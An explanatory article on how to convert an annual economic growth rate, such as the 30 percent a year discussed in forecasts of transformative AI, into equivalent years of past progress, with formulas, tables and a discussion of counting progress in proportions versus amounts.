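# How much technological change an annual growth rate packs into a given period

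## Growth rates, technological change and the claims that link them

An economic growth rate is the percentage by which an economy's output rises in a year. World output has grown by about 3 percent a year on average since 1900. Writers on artificial intelligence sometimes discuss far higher rates, and because 30 percent a year is hard to picture, they describe it by how many years of ordinary technological progress would happen in a shorter period. Tom Davidson (2021) wrote in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), that if the world economy grew by 30 percent a year, ten years would bring "as much technological and economic progress as has happened in the last 100 years".

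At 3 percent annual growth, the world economy doubles every 20 to 30 years, and at 30 percent it would double every two or three. Growth would be ten times as fast, so by this reasoning each year would bring as much technological change as ten years do now, and a decade would bring a century's worth. Davidson means this as an average across fields. Fundamental physics might advance no faster than it does today, as long as other fields advanced fast enough to make up for it.

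The growth rate by itself supports only the economic half of the phrase "technological and economic progress". The technological half follows if technology and output advance together, and whether they do depends on what counts as progress, which kind of output is meant, and which past period is used for comparison. Depending on these choices, a decade of 30 percent annual growth equals anywhere from less than a century to several centuries of past progress.

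### Where the 30 percent came from

The growth rate associated with "transformative AI" began as an analogy with the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky's 2016 *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defined the term for Open Philanthropy as future AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition included no growth rate, but Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the same organisation, added one while drafting a forecast of when such AI might arrive. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra reasoned that growth was roughly 0.1 percent a year before the Industrial Revolution and roughly 1 percent after it, so AI of similar importance ought to speed growth up tenfold again. Starting from 2 or 3 percent, that means growth of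 about 20 to 30 percent a year in gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year.

In the conversation that Filan (2021) published as *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra said she defined a kind of software by its effect on growth so that she could describe AI's impact on the world without first settling whether it would be one program or many, or whether it could have feelings. She used growth to gauge upheaval and did not offer it as a measure of the number or quality of new inventions, which don't have to keep pace with upheaval.

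Cotra's draft put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80 percent. That estimate would be untenable if economics gave strong grounds for expecting 3 percent growth until then. To test it, Davidson (2021) asked how likely GWP growth was to exceed 30 percent a year by 2100, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a much longer companion to the post. Davidson called such growth "explosive". The 30 percent threshold is the top of Cotra's range. It is also the next tenfold step in the estimates of past GWP that Davidson used, in which growth first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900.

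Thresholds such as 30 percent annual growth are conventions, since nothing in particular happens to an economy at 30 percent that would not happen at 25. The Yale economist William Nordhaus had earlier chosen 20 percent, using "Singularity" in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) for the time when growth crosses that rate. Calling 30 percent "ten times the present rate" is accurate only while the present rate stays near 3 percent. It is near that now, as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world growth of 3.1 percent this year, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The 30 percent figure is still used in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which includes a scenario based on the forecasts of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in which growth reaches 15 percent in 2027 and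 30 percent from 2028.

### What the measures count

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Final goods and services exclude whatever producers use up in production. When a baker turns a dollar's worth of flour into a three-dollar loaf, the flour and the loaf together add three dollars to GDP, not four.

GWP is the same sum for the whole world. It also equals the number of people multiplied by their average income, since one person's spending is another's income. Eight billion people with an average income of $10,000 have a GWP of $80 trillion. GWP can double because the population doubles or because average income does. Output per person is GWP divided by population, so it doesn't rise when GWP grows only because there are more people. If GWP grows by 3 percent while the population grows by 1 percent, output per person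 grows by about 2 percent.

The figure for world growth depends on how much weight each country gets. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives its overview of the world economy twice, the second time weighting countries by market exchange rates, which gives poorer countries less weight.

These growth rates are adjusted for inflation, so a country whose total sales and prices both rise by 30 percent has not grown. This adjustment is hard to do well because products change. If this year's phone costs the same as last year's but works better, statisticians have to put a value on the improvement. Nordhaus concluded from the evidence that they undervalue such improvements in several sectors, with mobile phones a clear case. A product that did not exist last year has no earlier price to compare with. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a wave of new kinds of product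 from AI could make GDP seriously ambiguous for this sort of reason.

A frontier economy is a country at the highest existing level of technology and income. Economists usually use the United States as the example. Its GDP per person has grown by about 2.0 percent a year since the late nineteenth century, as Charles Jones shows in *The Facts of Economic Growth*. Countries behind the frontier can grow faster by copying existing technology. A factory in a poor country raises gross world product (GWP) when it installs a machine that American factories bought twenty years ago, though nobody has invented anything. Many economists therefore split GWP growth into frontier growth, catch-up growth and population growth. The last two account for a good part of the familiar 3 percent annual growth in GWP.

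Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of combined labour and capital. A workshop that makes 102 chairs instead of 100 with the same carpenters, hours and saws has raised its TFP by 2 percent. If it had made the extra chairs by buying more saws, output per worker would still have risen, but TFP might not have changed. In their textbook, Krugman and Wells attribute rising output per worker to more equipment, more education and skill, and better technology. TFP is what remains after economists subtract the contribution of the inputs, and they usually use it as a stand-in for the level of technology. Nordhaus's figures show it growing by 1.0 percent a year in the United States between 2000 and 2014, half the long-run rate for GDP per person.

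### Why output stands in for technology

Technology has no unit of its own, but different technologies, such as vaccines and jet engines, can be added up by what people pay for them. Nordhaus makes this point against computer scientists who forecast a growth explosion from the falling cost of computing. An improvement in one process matters to the economy in proportion to the value of what the process produces, so a forecaster has to weight the improvement by that value.

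Growth theory supplies another reason. In the models that economists use to project output far ahead, production depends on labour, capital and technology. If a country keeps adding machines while its workforce and technology stay the same, each new machine adds less output than the one before, because the same workers have more machines to run. If it adds workers as well, total output rises, but so does the number of people sharing it. Only better technology can keep raising output per person for decades. In these models, as Davidson explains, the long-run growth rate of output is the growth rate of labour plus the growth rate of technology, so GDP per person grows at the same rate as technology.

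Inferring technological progress from growth figures on this basis is somewhat circular, because "technology" in such a model means whatever raises output apart from labour and capital. That includes better management but excludes a brilliant invention that leaves production unchanged. The equality also holds for output per person in the long run, whereas Davidson's 30 percent refers to total output over a single decade.

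Outside the models, technology can advance rapidly while barely affecting output. Benjamin Jones, one of several economists Davidson asked to review the work before publication, gives the example of corn in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with a single combine. As advances like that made food cheaper, farming shrank from about half of GDP to a couple of percent, so further advances in harvesting now add little to output. Computing is harder to reconcile with the claim that 30 percent growth means a century of progress per decade. Under Moore's Law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by more than 30 percent a year, yet US productivity growth has, if anything, slowed.

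Jones sees these cases as reasons to doubt that 30 percent growth will ever happen. They also affect how much technological change such growth would involve. When the fastest-improving products make up a shrinking share of total output, output can grow at 30 percent only if the slow parts of the economy (Jones mentions crossing town and mending a broken limb) also speed up enormously. That might well be more technological change than Davidson's century, spread over many more activities.

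Anton Korinek, another economist among the reviewers, began by asking "growth in what?" GDP counts what people consume and the equipment for producing it. It leaves out the electricity and maintenance that an AI system uses up, because these are intermediate goods, like a baker's flour. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek imagines two islands that trade with each other. The humans on one sell oil, and their technology hardly changes. The AIs on the other double their technology every year and sell the humans excellent services, but these are a small part of what humans buy, and the price of energy keeps rising. Human GDP grows only modestly each year, even though the AIs' technology is advancing faster than any in history. Korinek regarded something like this as one of the central possibilities, which is a serious objection to using GWP to detect transformative AI.

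Output can also grow quickly while few new products appear. Davidson, replying to Jones, pointed out that some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, against a world average of about $10,000. If advanced AI gave everybody the same goods and services within 18 years, output per person would rise a hundredfold, which is growth of 30 percent a year. Production methods would have to change radically, but rich people can already buy everything that would be produced, so someone who had heard "ten times faster" and expected 180 years' worth of new products would find very few.

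### What a conversion has to settle

Converting a growth rate into years of technological progress involves several choices, which people who quote the result rarely mention. The first is the formula. Growth compounds, so a sound method is to calculate how long the slower rate would take to multiply output by the same factor. Dividing 30 by 3 is quicker but ignores compounding.

The method of counting progress can matter far more. Jones estimates that 25 years of 30 percent growth would make people about 1,000 times richer (the exact figure is nearer 700). American income is now about 100 times the level at which people starve, so Jones concludes that those 25 years would have to contain ten times all the gains of human history. The same 25 years contain 250 years of progress under Davidson's rule. The results differ because Jones divides the future multiple by the past one, while Davidson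 in effect counts equal percentage steps. Adding up the dollars gained would give a third answer.

One also has to specify what is growing. Thirty percent growth in GWP could include more people and more copying, while 30 percent growth in output per person excludes population growth. Thirty percent growth in TFP would be a much stronger claim about technology than either. The baseline, the past growth rate used for comparison, has to measure the same quantity. It might be 3 percent for GWP, 2 percent for American output per person or 1 percent for recent American TFP, and a hundred years of growth at 1 percent adds up to far less than a hundred years at 3 percent. Comparing 30 percent GWP growth with a 2 percent baseline for output per person, which is easy to do by accident, means counting the contribution of population growth as technological change.

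Once the choices are made, the answer still needs checking against things that growth rates leave out, such as the cause of the progress and the sequence of actual events. A century of progress in a decade requires somebody or something to do the research, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* bases its argument for such rapid progress on the growth of research effort instead of GDP. A drug trial or a power station may take nearly as long in a fast-growing economy as in a slow one. Published forecasts also need checking before they are compared, because two forecasts of "30 percent" may refer to different quantities and baselines.

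## Convert an annual rate into years of past growth

An economy growing by 30 percent a year multiplies its output by 1.3 every year. Output of 100 becomes 130 after one year and 169 after two, because the second year's 30 percent applies to the whole 130. Over T years at an annual rate g (0.3 for 30 percent), output multiplies by (1 + g)ᵀ, which is called the growth factor. For ten years at 30 percent, the growth factor is 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8.

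A decade of growth at 30 percent a year multiplies output by 13.8. At the baseline rate, which Davidson took to be 3 percent, output grows by a factor of 13.5 in 88 years (1.03⁸⁸) and 13.9 in 89 years. The decade therefore equals just under 89 equivalent years, meaning years at the baseline rate that give the same growth factor.

### Logarithms and the conversion formula

Logarithms give the same answer without trial and error. The logarithm of a number is the exponent that turns a fixed base into that number. In base 10, the logarithm of 100 is 2 and the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Multiplying 100 by 1,000 gives 100,000, whose logarithm is 5, the sum of 2 and 3. So multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, and raising a number to the power T multiplies its logarithm by T.

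The conversion works with logarithms of any base. Economists generally use the natural logarithm (ln on a calculator), whose base is about 2.718. It is convenient because ln(1 + g) is nearly equal to g when the growth rate g is small. For example, at 3% growth, ln 1.03 is about 0.0296.

The natural logarithm of the growth factor is the log growth. A year at 30 percent has a log growth of ln 1.3, or 0.262, and ten such years have 2.62. Since a year at 3 percent has 0.0296, it takes 2.62 divided by 0.0296, or about 89, of those years to match the decade. In general, N years at a baseline rate b match T years at rate g when (1 + b)ᴺ = (1 + g)ᵀ. Taking logarithms of both sides gives N × ln(1 + b) = T × ln(1 + g), and so

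N = T × ln(1 + g) / ln(1 + b)

The formula also gives the time a faster-growing economy needs to match a given period of past growth. A hundred years of growth at 3 percent a year add up to a log growth of 2.96, which an economy growing by 30 percent a year reaches in 11.3 years.

Doubling times offer a check that is easier to picture. At an annual growth rate g, output doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is 2.64 years at 30 percent and 23.4 years at 3 percent. Ten years at 30 percent contain about 3.8 doublings, which would take 89 years at 3 percent.

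The formula needs only a growth factor, so it works even without a quoted annual rate. In one scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI research effort grows fivefold every year and the level of technology rises about 50-fold in a decade. The paper equates this with more than 300 years of ordinary progress, taking 1.25 percent as the usual annual growth of total factor productivity (TFP). Dividing ln 50 by ln 1.0125 gives 315 years. A 3 percent baseline would give only 132 years, but that is a growth rate for world output and so is the wrong baseline for TFP.

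Besides being convenient, logarithms make equivalent years add up across periods. If one period brings 40 equivalent years and the next brings 50, the two together should bring 90. Percentages don't add up this way. *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?* (Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia, 1980) gives the example of two successive rises of 5 percent, which make 10.25 percent. It shows that the only measures of relative change that do add up are the logarithm of the ratio of the new value to the old, and fixed multiples of that logarithm. This is because an additive measure must assign to the product of two ratios the sum of what it assigns to each, and logarithms are the only continuous functions that do this.

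Equivalent years are one of those multiples, scaled so that a year of baseline growth counts as 1. Decibels are another. The proof assumes that progress is counted in proportions, so someone who would rather count the dollars gained has no reason to accept it.

### Why dividing 30 by 3 gives too many years

A year of growth at 30 percent is worth 8.9 years at 3 percent. Davidson's round figure of a century treats it as worth ten, but ten years at 3 percent raise output by 34.4 percent, because each year's growth enlarges the base for the next. A decade would therefore need growth of 34.4 percent a year to equal a full century at 3 percent.

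The error grows with the rate. For a decade at 10 percent, dividing by 3 gives 33 equivalent years instead of the correct 32. For a decade at 100 percent, it gives 333 instead of 234.

Division gives the wrong answer because it uses g instead of ln(1 + g). Economists call ln(1 + g) the continuous growth rate because it would produce the same total if growth compounded at every instant instead of once a year. Groth (2015), in *Lecture notes in Economic Growth*, points out that the difference hardly matters at ordinary rates. Annual growth of 4 percent is a continuous rate of 3.9 percent, and 10 percent becomes 9.5 percent, but 100 percent becomes 69 percent. When both rates are continuous, division is exact, so a decade at 30 percent produces the same total growth as a century at 3 percent.

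The "Rule of 70", which estimates doubling time by dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate, is inaccurate at high growth rates for the same reason. *Growth Math*, a teaching text, shows that the rule works well at 2 percent but badly at 70 percent, where it gives a doubling time for output of 1 year instead of 1.3. At 30 percent, it gives 2.3 years instead of 2.6.

An error of 11 years in 100 probably doesn't matter much in a rough statement about growth. The choice of baseline changes the answer by far more.

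### Conversions for rates from 2 to 100 percent

People writing about AI have mentioned a wide range of growth rates. According to OODA Loop's *Will AI Soon Lead to Double Digit Growth*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to allow for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which the article interprets as 100 percent a year. The article also introduces an opinion piece arguing that double-digit growth in advanced economies is extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The 20 percent row below is the threshold Nordhaus chose for a "Singularity".

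| Annual growth | Doubling time (years) | Growth factor, 10 years | Growth factor, 25 years | Equivalent years in a decade, 2% baseline | Equivalent years in a decade, 3% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 1.63 | 3.39 | 25 | 17 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.59 | 10.8 | 48 | 32 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.05 | 32.9 | 71 | 47 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.19 | 95.4 | 92 | 62 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 | 706 | 132 | 89 |
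| 100% | 1.0 | 1,024 | 33.6 million | 350 | 234 |

For a period other than ten years, the number of equivalent years is proportional to the period's length, so 25 years at 30 percent produce as much growth as 222 years at a 3 percent baseline.

Using a 2 percent baseline instead of a 3 percent one makes every answer about half as large again. It also lowers the annual growth needed to fit a century of past growth into a decade from 34.4 percent to 21.9 percent. Even rounding the baseline changes the results noticeably. According to Groth's figures, American GDP per person grew 1.89 percent a year between 1870 and 2006. With that baseline, a decade of 30 percent annual growth equals 140 years of past growth, not the 132 in the table. Quoting such results to the nearest year is useful only for checking the arithmetic.

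### When the growth rate changes

The table assumes constant growth. If growth varies, the total log growth is the sum of each year's log growth. Suppose that growth is 3 percent in the first year, 6 in the second, 9 in the third and so on, reaching 30 percent in the tenth. The logarithms of the ten annual growth factors add up to 1.50. This gives a total growth factor of 4.5, or 51 equivalent years at a 3 percent baseline, which is fewer than if growth had been 30 percent every year.

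A year of decline has negative log growth, so it subtracts from the total. A fall of 20 percent exactly cancels a rise of 25 percent, because the natural logarithms of 0.80 and 1.25 are −0.223 and 0.223.

When the growth rate changes smoothly, the same sum becomes the area under a graph of the continuous growth rate against time. Log growth over a very short interval is the rate multiplied by the interval's length, which is the area of a thin strip under the curve. Adding up the strips gives the total log growth.

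If the continuous rate rises in a straight line from 3 to 30 percent over ten years, its average is 16.5 percent, and the area under the line is 0.165 × 10, or 1.65. The growth factor is 2.718 raised to the power 1.65, or 5.2. Dividing 1.65 by a continuous baseline of 0.03 gives 55 equivalent years (nearly 56 if the baseline is 3 percent a year with annual compounding). Only 16 of the 55 come in the first five years. The yearly example has the same average rate but a lower total, because an annual rate of 30 percent is a continuous rate of only 26 percent.

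Averaging annual growth rates is only approximate, whereas continuous rates average exactly, as the textbook chapter *Preliminaries* explains. Growth of 8 percent followed by 4 percent is equivalent to a steady 5.98 percent, slightly below the average of 6. The gap widens when growth is fast and uneven. A year of 60 percent growth followed by a year of none averages 30 percent, but output rises by 60 percent over the two years, while a steady 30 percent would raise it by 69 percent. The UN Statistics Division avoids the problem by using a geometric mean, which in effect averages the logarithms.

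When a published average serves as the baseline, the method used to calculate it matters. The World Bank's *Methodologies* describes two. Some of the Bank's average rates depend only on the first and last values. These reproduce the growth factor exactly, but a slump or boom in either year can distort them. Where a series is long enough, the Bank instead fits a straight line to the logarithms of all the annual values. The resulting rate is more representative of the period, but it may not reproduce the growth between the first year and the last.

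### How long the growth lasts

Equivalent years increase in proportion to the length of a boom, while the growth factor increases exponentially. A second decade at 30 percent doubles the equivalent years from 89 to 178, but raises the growth factor from 13.8 to 190. Benjamin Jones calculated that if income per person grew by 30 percent a year for a century, it would end up about 250 billion times as high. He regarded this as practically the same as a mathematical singularity, in which income becomes infinite.

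The figure of 250 billion is startling partly because compounding at any rate produces huge multiples given enough time. Growth of 2 percent a year, which most people consider normal, would reach the same multiple in about 1,300 years. The calculation shows that 30 percent growth would lead to very different futures depending on how long it continued, but it doesn't by itself show that such growth is impossible. Jones also concluded that duration matters, and thought sustained growth at that rate very extreme but a limited period of it, "like a decade", more plausible. Davidson agreed that 30 percent growth in income per person becomes less plausible the longer it lasts, but thought an economy in which AIs and robots also count as consumers might keep it up for longer.

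Over much longer periods, physical limits matter even at ordinary growth rates. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates that 2 percent annual growth for 8,200 years would make the world economy about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Karnofsky can imagine technology that would allow this but doesn't expect it. Growth would reach the same limit in about 600 years at 30 percent a year, and within about 250 years at 100 percent.

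Each of these limits equals roughly 8,000 years of growth at 2 percent, because they all represent the same total log growth at different speeds. They don't rule out a decade of 30 percent growth, or even the century that Jones found so extreme, so objections to those have to be based on economics and engineering.

### Common errors

The simplest mistake is to add annual rates instead of compounding them. Ten years of growth at 30 percent then appear to raise output by 300 percent, to four times its starting level, when compounding raises it to 13.8 times that level. A hundred years at 3 percent also add up to 300 percent, so the decade and the century appear to match, which makes the mistake hard to notice.

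Counting doublings can catch larger errors. *Growth Math* describes asking a free version of ChatGPT in 2023 for the annual growth rate of a population that rose from 2.4 million to 188 million over 10,000 years. The answer was 3 percent. But at 3 percent a population doubles about every 23 years, so this one would have grown that much in under two centuries. The correct rate is about 0.04 percent.

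Another error is to mix nominal growth, which includes rising prices, with real growth, which doesn't. The World Bank normally calculates growth from constant-price series, so its figures are real. The statistical handbook of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, uses current prices for growth rates of money values unless otherwise specified, according to UNCTAD's *Calculation methods*. If real output grows by 3 percent while prices rise by 10 percent, nominal output grows by 13.3 percent. Ten years of that nominal growth would convert to 42 equivalent years at a real baseline of 3 percent, 32 of which would come from inflation.

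People also quote a peak year as if the rate were sustained. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines explosive growth by a single year in which real GWP exceeds 130 percent of its highest previous level, so a rebound from a crash doesn't count. One year at 30 percent is worth 8.9 equivalent years at a 3 percent baseline, a tenth of what a decade at that rate would bring. OODA Loop quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". A decade in which growth climbs gradually and reaches 30 percent only at the end would fit that wording, and it would bring between 50 and 56 equivalent years.

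Finally, some forecasts give only the growth that AI would add. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists forecasts by "annual excess growth", including 2.8 percent from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. If growth would otherwise have been 2 percent, the rate to convert is 4.8 percent, and a decade at that rate brings as much growth as 24 years at 2 percent. Converting 2.8 percent instead would wrongly give 14 years.

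## Decide whether to count progress in proportions or in amounts

Equivalent years treat every doubling as the same amount of progress. An economy's growth from 100 to 200 counts the same as its earlier growth from 10 to 20, whereas counting the amounts added would give the later doubling ten times the weight. Both methods are defensible, but at high growth rates their results differ so much that a claim about "years of progress" means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

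### All of human history "ten times over"

Benjamin Jones claims that 25 years of 30 percent growth would have to contain all the gains of human history ten times over. This claim is a good test because its numbers are simple. If starvation income is set at 1, then on Jones's figures income is 100 today and 100,000 after the boom. The table compares the boom with history in three ways. Its last column replaces Jones's rounded growth factor of 1,000 with the more accurate 706.

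| What one compares | All of history | The next 25 years | Ratio | Ratio with the exact factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log growth | 4.6 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Growth factor | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 7 |
| Income added | 99 | 99,900 | 1,009 | 712 |

Dividing the growth factors, as Jones did, is the one method to avoid, because the results for parts of a period don't add up to the result for the whole. Suppose the 25 years are split into two equal halves. Each half multiplies income by 31.6, which is 0.316 of history's hundredfold gain, so the halves add up to 0.63 histories, while the whole counts as ten. A period with no change in income would have a growth factor of 1 and so would count as a hundredth of human history. Measuring progress by log growth or by amounts avoids both problems. To repeat history's proportional gain ten times, income would have to grow a hundredfold ten times in a row,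 which takes about 176 years at 30 percent.

One and a half histories' worth of progress in 25 years is still startling. Davidson replied by questioning the use of income per person to measure history, not the arithmetic. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE, income per person hardly rose, but the population grew by orders of magnitude because better technology let the same land feed more people. Measured by income alone, all of history amounts to 233 years of growth at 2 percent. Growth since 1870 accounts for about 150 of those years, which leaves about 80 for everything earlier, including farming, writing and metalworking.

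Including population makes a large difference. If the population had grown a thousandfold over the same history (a round number for illustration), total output would have grown 100,000-fold. Twenty-five years of 30 percent growth in total output would then equal about 0.6 of history's log growth.

Davidson called the point minor and still thought a century of progress in ten years would be extreme. Jones accepted that early progress had partly gone into population growth and that the comparison with all of human history might be overstated, but then questioned instead how long such growth could last.

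### A decade of 30 percent growth in amounts

An economy with an output of 100 that grows by 3 percent adds 3 this year. If it instead grew by 30 percent a year for a decade, its output would rise by 1,279 to 1,379. At 3 a year, the same increase would take 426 years. In general, if output grows by a factor of F and the baseline growth rate is b, the same increase would take (F − 1) / b years at the amount added this year.

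| Period of growth | Equivalent years, 3% baseline | Years at today's increment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years at 3% | 10 | 11 |
| 100 years at 3% | 100 | 607 |
| 10 years at 10% | 32 | 53 |
| 10 years at 30% | 89 | 426 |
| 20 years at 30% | 178 | 6,300 |
| 10 years at 100% | 234 | 34,100 |

In the second row, a century of ordinary growth counts as 607 years, because an economy growing at a steady percentage adds more every year. Each time it doubles, it adds as much as in its whole previous history. At 3 percent that happens every 23 years, so an announcement that the next quarter century will add more output than all of history so far describes ordinary growth.

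Counting in amounts also makes the answer depend on which year's increment is used as the unit. If growth has been 3 percent a year for a century, the annual increment a hundred years ago was about a nineteenth of today's, and the decade at 30 percent would contain about 8,200 increments of that size. The proportional count is 89 years whether the comparison is with today or a century ago.

### Kurzweil's 20,000 years

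In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) predicted that the twenty-first century would bring "on the order of twenty thousand years of progress" at the 2001 rate. The essay states the assumption behind this figure, that the rate of progress doubles every decade, but doesn't include the calculation. Its equations are for the growth of computing power.

The total depends on how the rate changes within each decade. If each decade runs at its starting rate throughout, the first contributes 10 years of progress, the second 20 and the tenth 5,120, for a total of 10,230. If each decade runs at its final rate throughout, every contribution doubles, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is the area under its curve, (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800. A smooth rise is the natural reading of the assumption, so 20,000 is about a third too high.

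Kurzweil probably used end-of-decade rates. The essay also predicts a century of progress in 25 calendar years, which matches those rates exactly, because ten years at double speed, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to 100. With a smooth rise it would take 30 years. Kurzweil's later article *Reinventing humanity* repeats the figure of 20,000 but is harder to reconcile with it. The article has 20 years of progress happening by 2014 and another 20 in the seven years after that. Those two steps would take about 12.5 and 6.6 years with a smooth rise, but ten and five with end-of-decade rates. The differences matter little for a claim about orders of magnitude, especially as Kurzweil also thought that the doubling itself was getting faster.

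The definition of a "year of progress" matters far more. If it is a fixed amount of technology, steady growth of 7.2 percent a year is enough to make the rate of progress double every decade. Measured in equivalent years, the twenty-first century would then contain 100 years of progress at the rate of 2000, with no speed-up. But if each year of progress multiplies technology by a fixed factor, the percentage growth rate itself doubles every decade. Kurzweil supports this second reading when he writes in the essay that independent innovations in computing multiply each other's effect, and that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing.

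If income per person is growing at 2 percent a year, 20,000 years of annual increases the size of today's would make people 401 times richer, the same as a century of growth at 6.2 percent a year. If the 20,000 are equivalent years, each adding 2 percent to the income of the year before, people would be 10¹⁷² times richer, a multiple far larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Kurzweil wasn't forecasting income, but anyone who uses his figure in an argument about growth has to choose between these two ways of counting.

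### Evidence that productivity grows by constant amounts

Economists normally assume that total factor productivity (TFP) grows by a fairly constant percentage. Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that it grows by a fairly constant amount. If American TFP is set at 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since. That increment was 2.45 percent growth at first, half that once TFP had doubled some 40 years later, and 1 percent after 60 years. On this view, the productivity slowdown that has puzzled economists is a fall in the percentage rate while the yearly increment stays the same.

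Philippon tested the idea with forecasts, because a straight line and a gentle exponential curve fit a few decades of past data about equally well. Both models fitted American TFP from 1947 to 1983, but when they were extended to 2019, the line stayed close to actual TFP and the curve overshot badly. Philippon then made ten-year forecasts for 23 countries between 1890 and 2019, updating each model's trend from earlier data only. The line did better in all 23, and the exponential model's errors were typically 30 to 60 percent larger. The result is particularly clear for Taiwan, where TFP followed the line while rising about fivefold between 1955 and 2017, enough for the two models to diverge widely.

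A single straight line doesn't fit TFP over centuries, so Philippon added breaks at which the increments suddenly grew. Two appear in British data, around 1650 and 1830, and another in American data, around 1930, as electrification spread. The new increments were 0.35, 0.82 and 3.26 percent of TFP at the time. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, a blog post published the same week, called the twentieth-century evidence compelling but the model incomplete. Philippon suggested that each year has a fixed 0.5 to 1 percent chance of a break. But growth has accelerated so much over the very long run that breaks would have to become larger and more frequent, which a fixed chance doesn't explain.

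A critic on the forum LessWrong complained in *Report likelihood ratios* that Philippon had not said how strongly the data favour the linear model. The critic calculated that the data on American TFP since 1954 are about 50 times as probable under that model. Nearly all of this advantage came from volatility. Percentage swings in TFP growth have shrunk since 1954, which the linear model predicts automatically because swings of constant size become smaller relative to a rising level. When the critic let volatility decline in both models, the ratio fell to 1.56, which would make someone who started out undecided 61 percent confident in the linear model.

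The critic also gave both models the same breaks in the long British series, and the result favored the exponential model by a factor of 3,742. The critic distrusted that number because a mistake in the code was more likely than such odds. In a comment under *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, the same critic generated 133 years of artificial TFP data from an exponential process. A line with one break consistently fitted the data better than the exponential model that had produced them. This weakens the case for Philippon's historical breaks, which rest on fitting past data, but hardly affects the forecasting tests.

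A follow-up paper, *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), has since supplied the missing probabilities. It gave the additive model an initial weight of only 10 percent and updated that weight according to how well each model forecast American TFP ten years ahead. The weight stayed near 10 percent until about the 1970s, then climbed to nearly 100 percent. It reached that level even when the paper allowed volatility to change, which partly answers the critic. The additive model's mean squared error was also less than half the exponential model's, a comparison that doesn't depend on assumptions about volatility.

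Abroad, the additive model did better in all but one of 23 countries, though the evidence for China was ambiguous. Callum Jones and colleagues also concede that they could not reject a model that curves upward more gently than the exponential one. So the evidence against constant percentage growth is fairly strong for the post-war decades, but the evidence for an exactly straight line is weaker.

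### What the evidence means for a conversion

If ordinary TFP growth comes in constant amounts, there is a case for measuring fast TFP growth in amounts too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* equated a 50-fold rise in technology with more than 300 years of progress at a baseline of 1.25 percent a year. If each year instead added a constant 1.25 percent of the starting level, the same rise would take 49 / 0.0125, or 3,920 years.

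Even if Philippon is right, the case for counting in amounts doesn't carry over to output or income. When TFP rises, businesses find it worthwhile to install more capital, which raises output per worker further. In Philippon's model, doubling TFP eventually multiplies output per worker by about 2.7. Yearly income gains therefore keep getting larger, though more slowly than under exponential growth. The table's figure of 426 years is calculated correctly, but the TFP data give no reason to prefer it to 89 years as a description of a decade of 30 percent annual output growth.

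Even whether TFP grows by constant amounts depends on how economists build the index. They can treat technology as multiplying output as a whole or as multiplying the work that labour does, and one index is a power of the other. If the first rises in a straight line, the second curves upward. Exponential growth is exponential in both, because any power of an exponential is still exponential. Philippon tried several versions on American data and found two that were about equally straight. One is an index for output as a whole that counts better education as technology, and the other is an index for labour that leaves education out.

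Both sides could also be right. Philippon mentions in a footnote that TFP might be the logarithm of the stock of knowledge. Knowledge growing by a steady percentage would then raise TFP by steady amounts, so counting TFP in amounts would mean counting knowledge in proportions. Equivalent years use the logarithm of TFP, so they would be taking the logarithm of knowledge twice.

A straight line since the 1930s is also little evidence about a boom at 30 percent, because such a boom would be a new break. Relative to the existing level, it would be about nine times as large as the break Philippon dates to the 1930s. Philippon finds exponential growth in services hard to imagine "short of a true AI revolution", which is the case forecasters of explosive growth have in mind.

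### Which count to use

For output and income, proportions are the better default. They come out the same in any currency and from any starting year, and they suit improvements that multiply one another. If a new chip design doubles a computer's speed and better wiring doubles it again, the computer is four times as fast, and the two changes should count equally, whichever came first. Measured in amounts, the second would count twice as much as the first.

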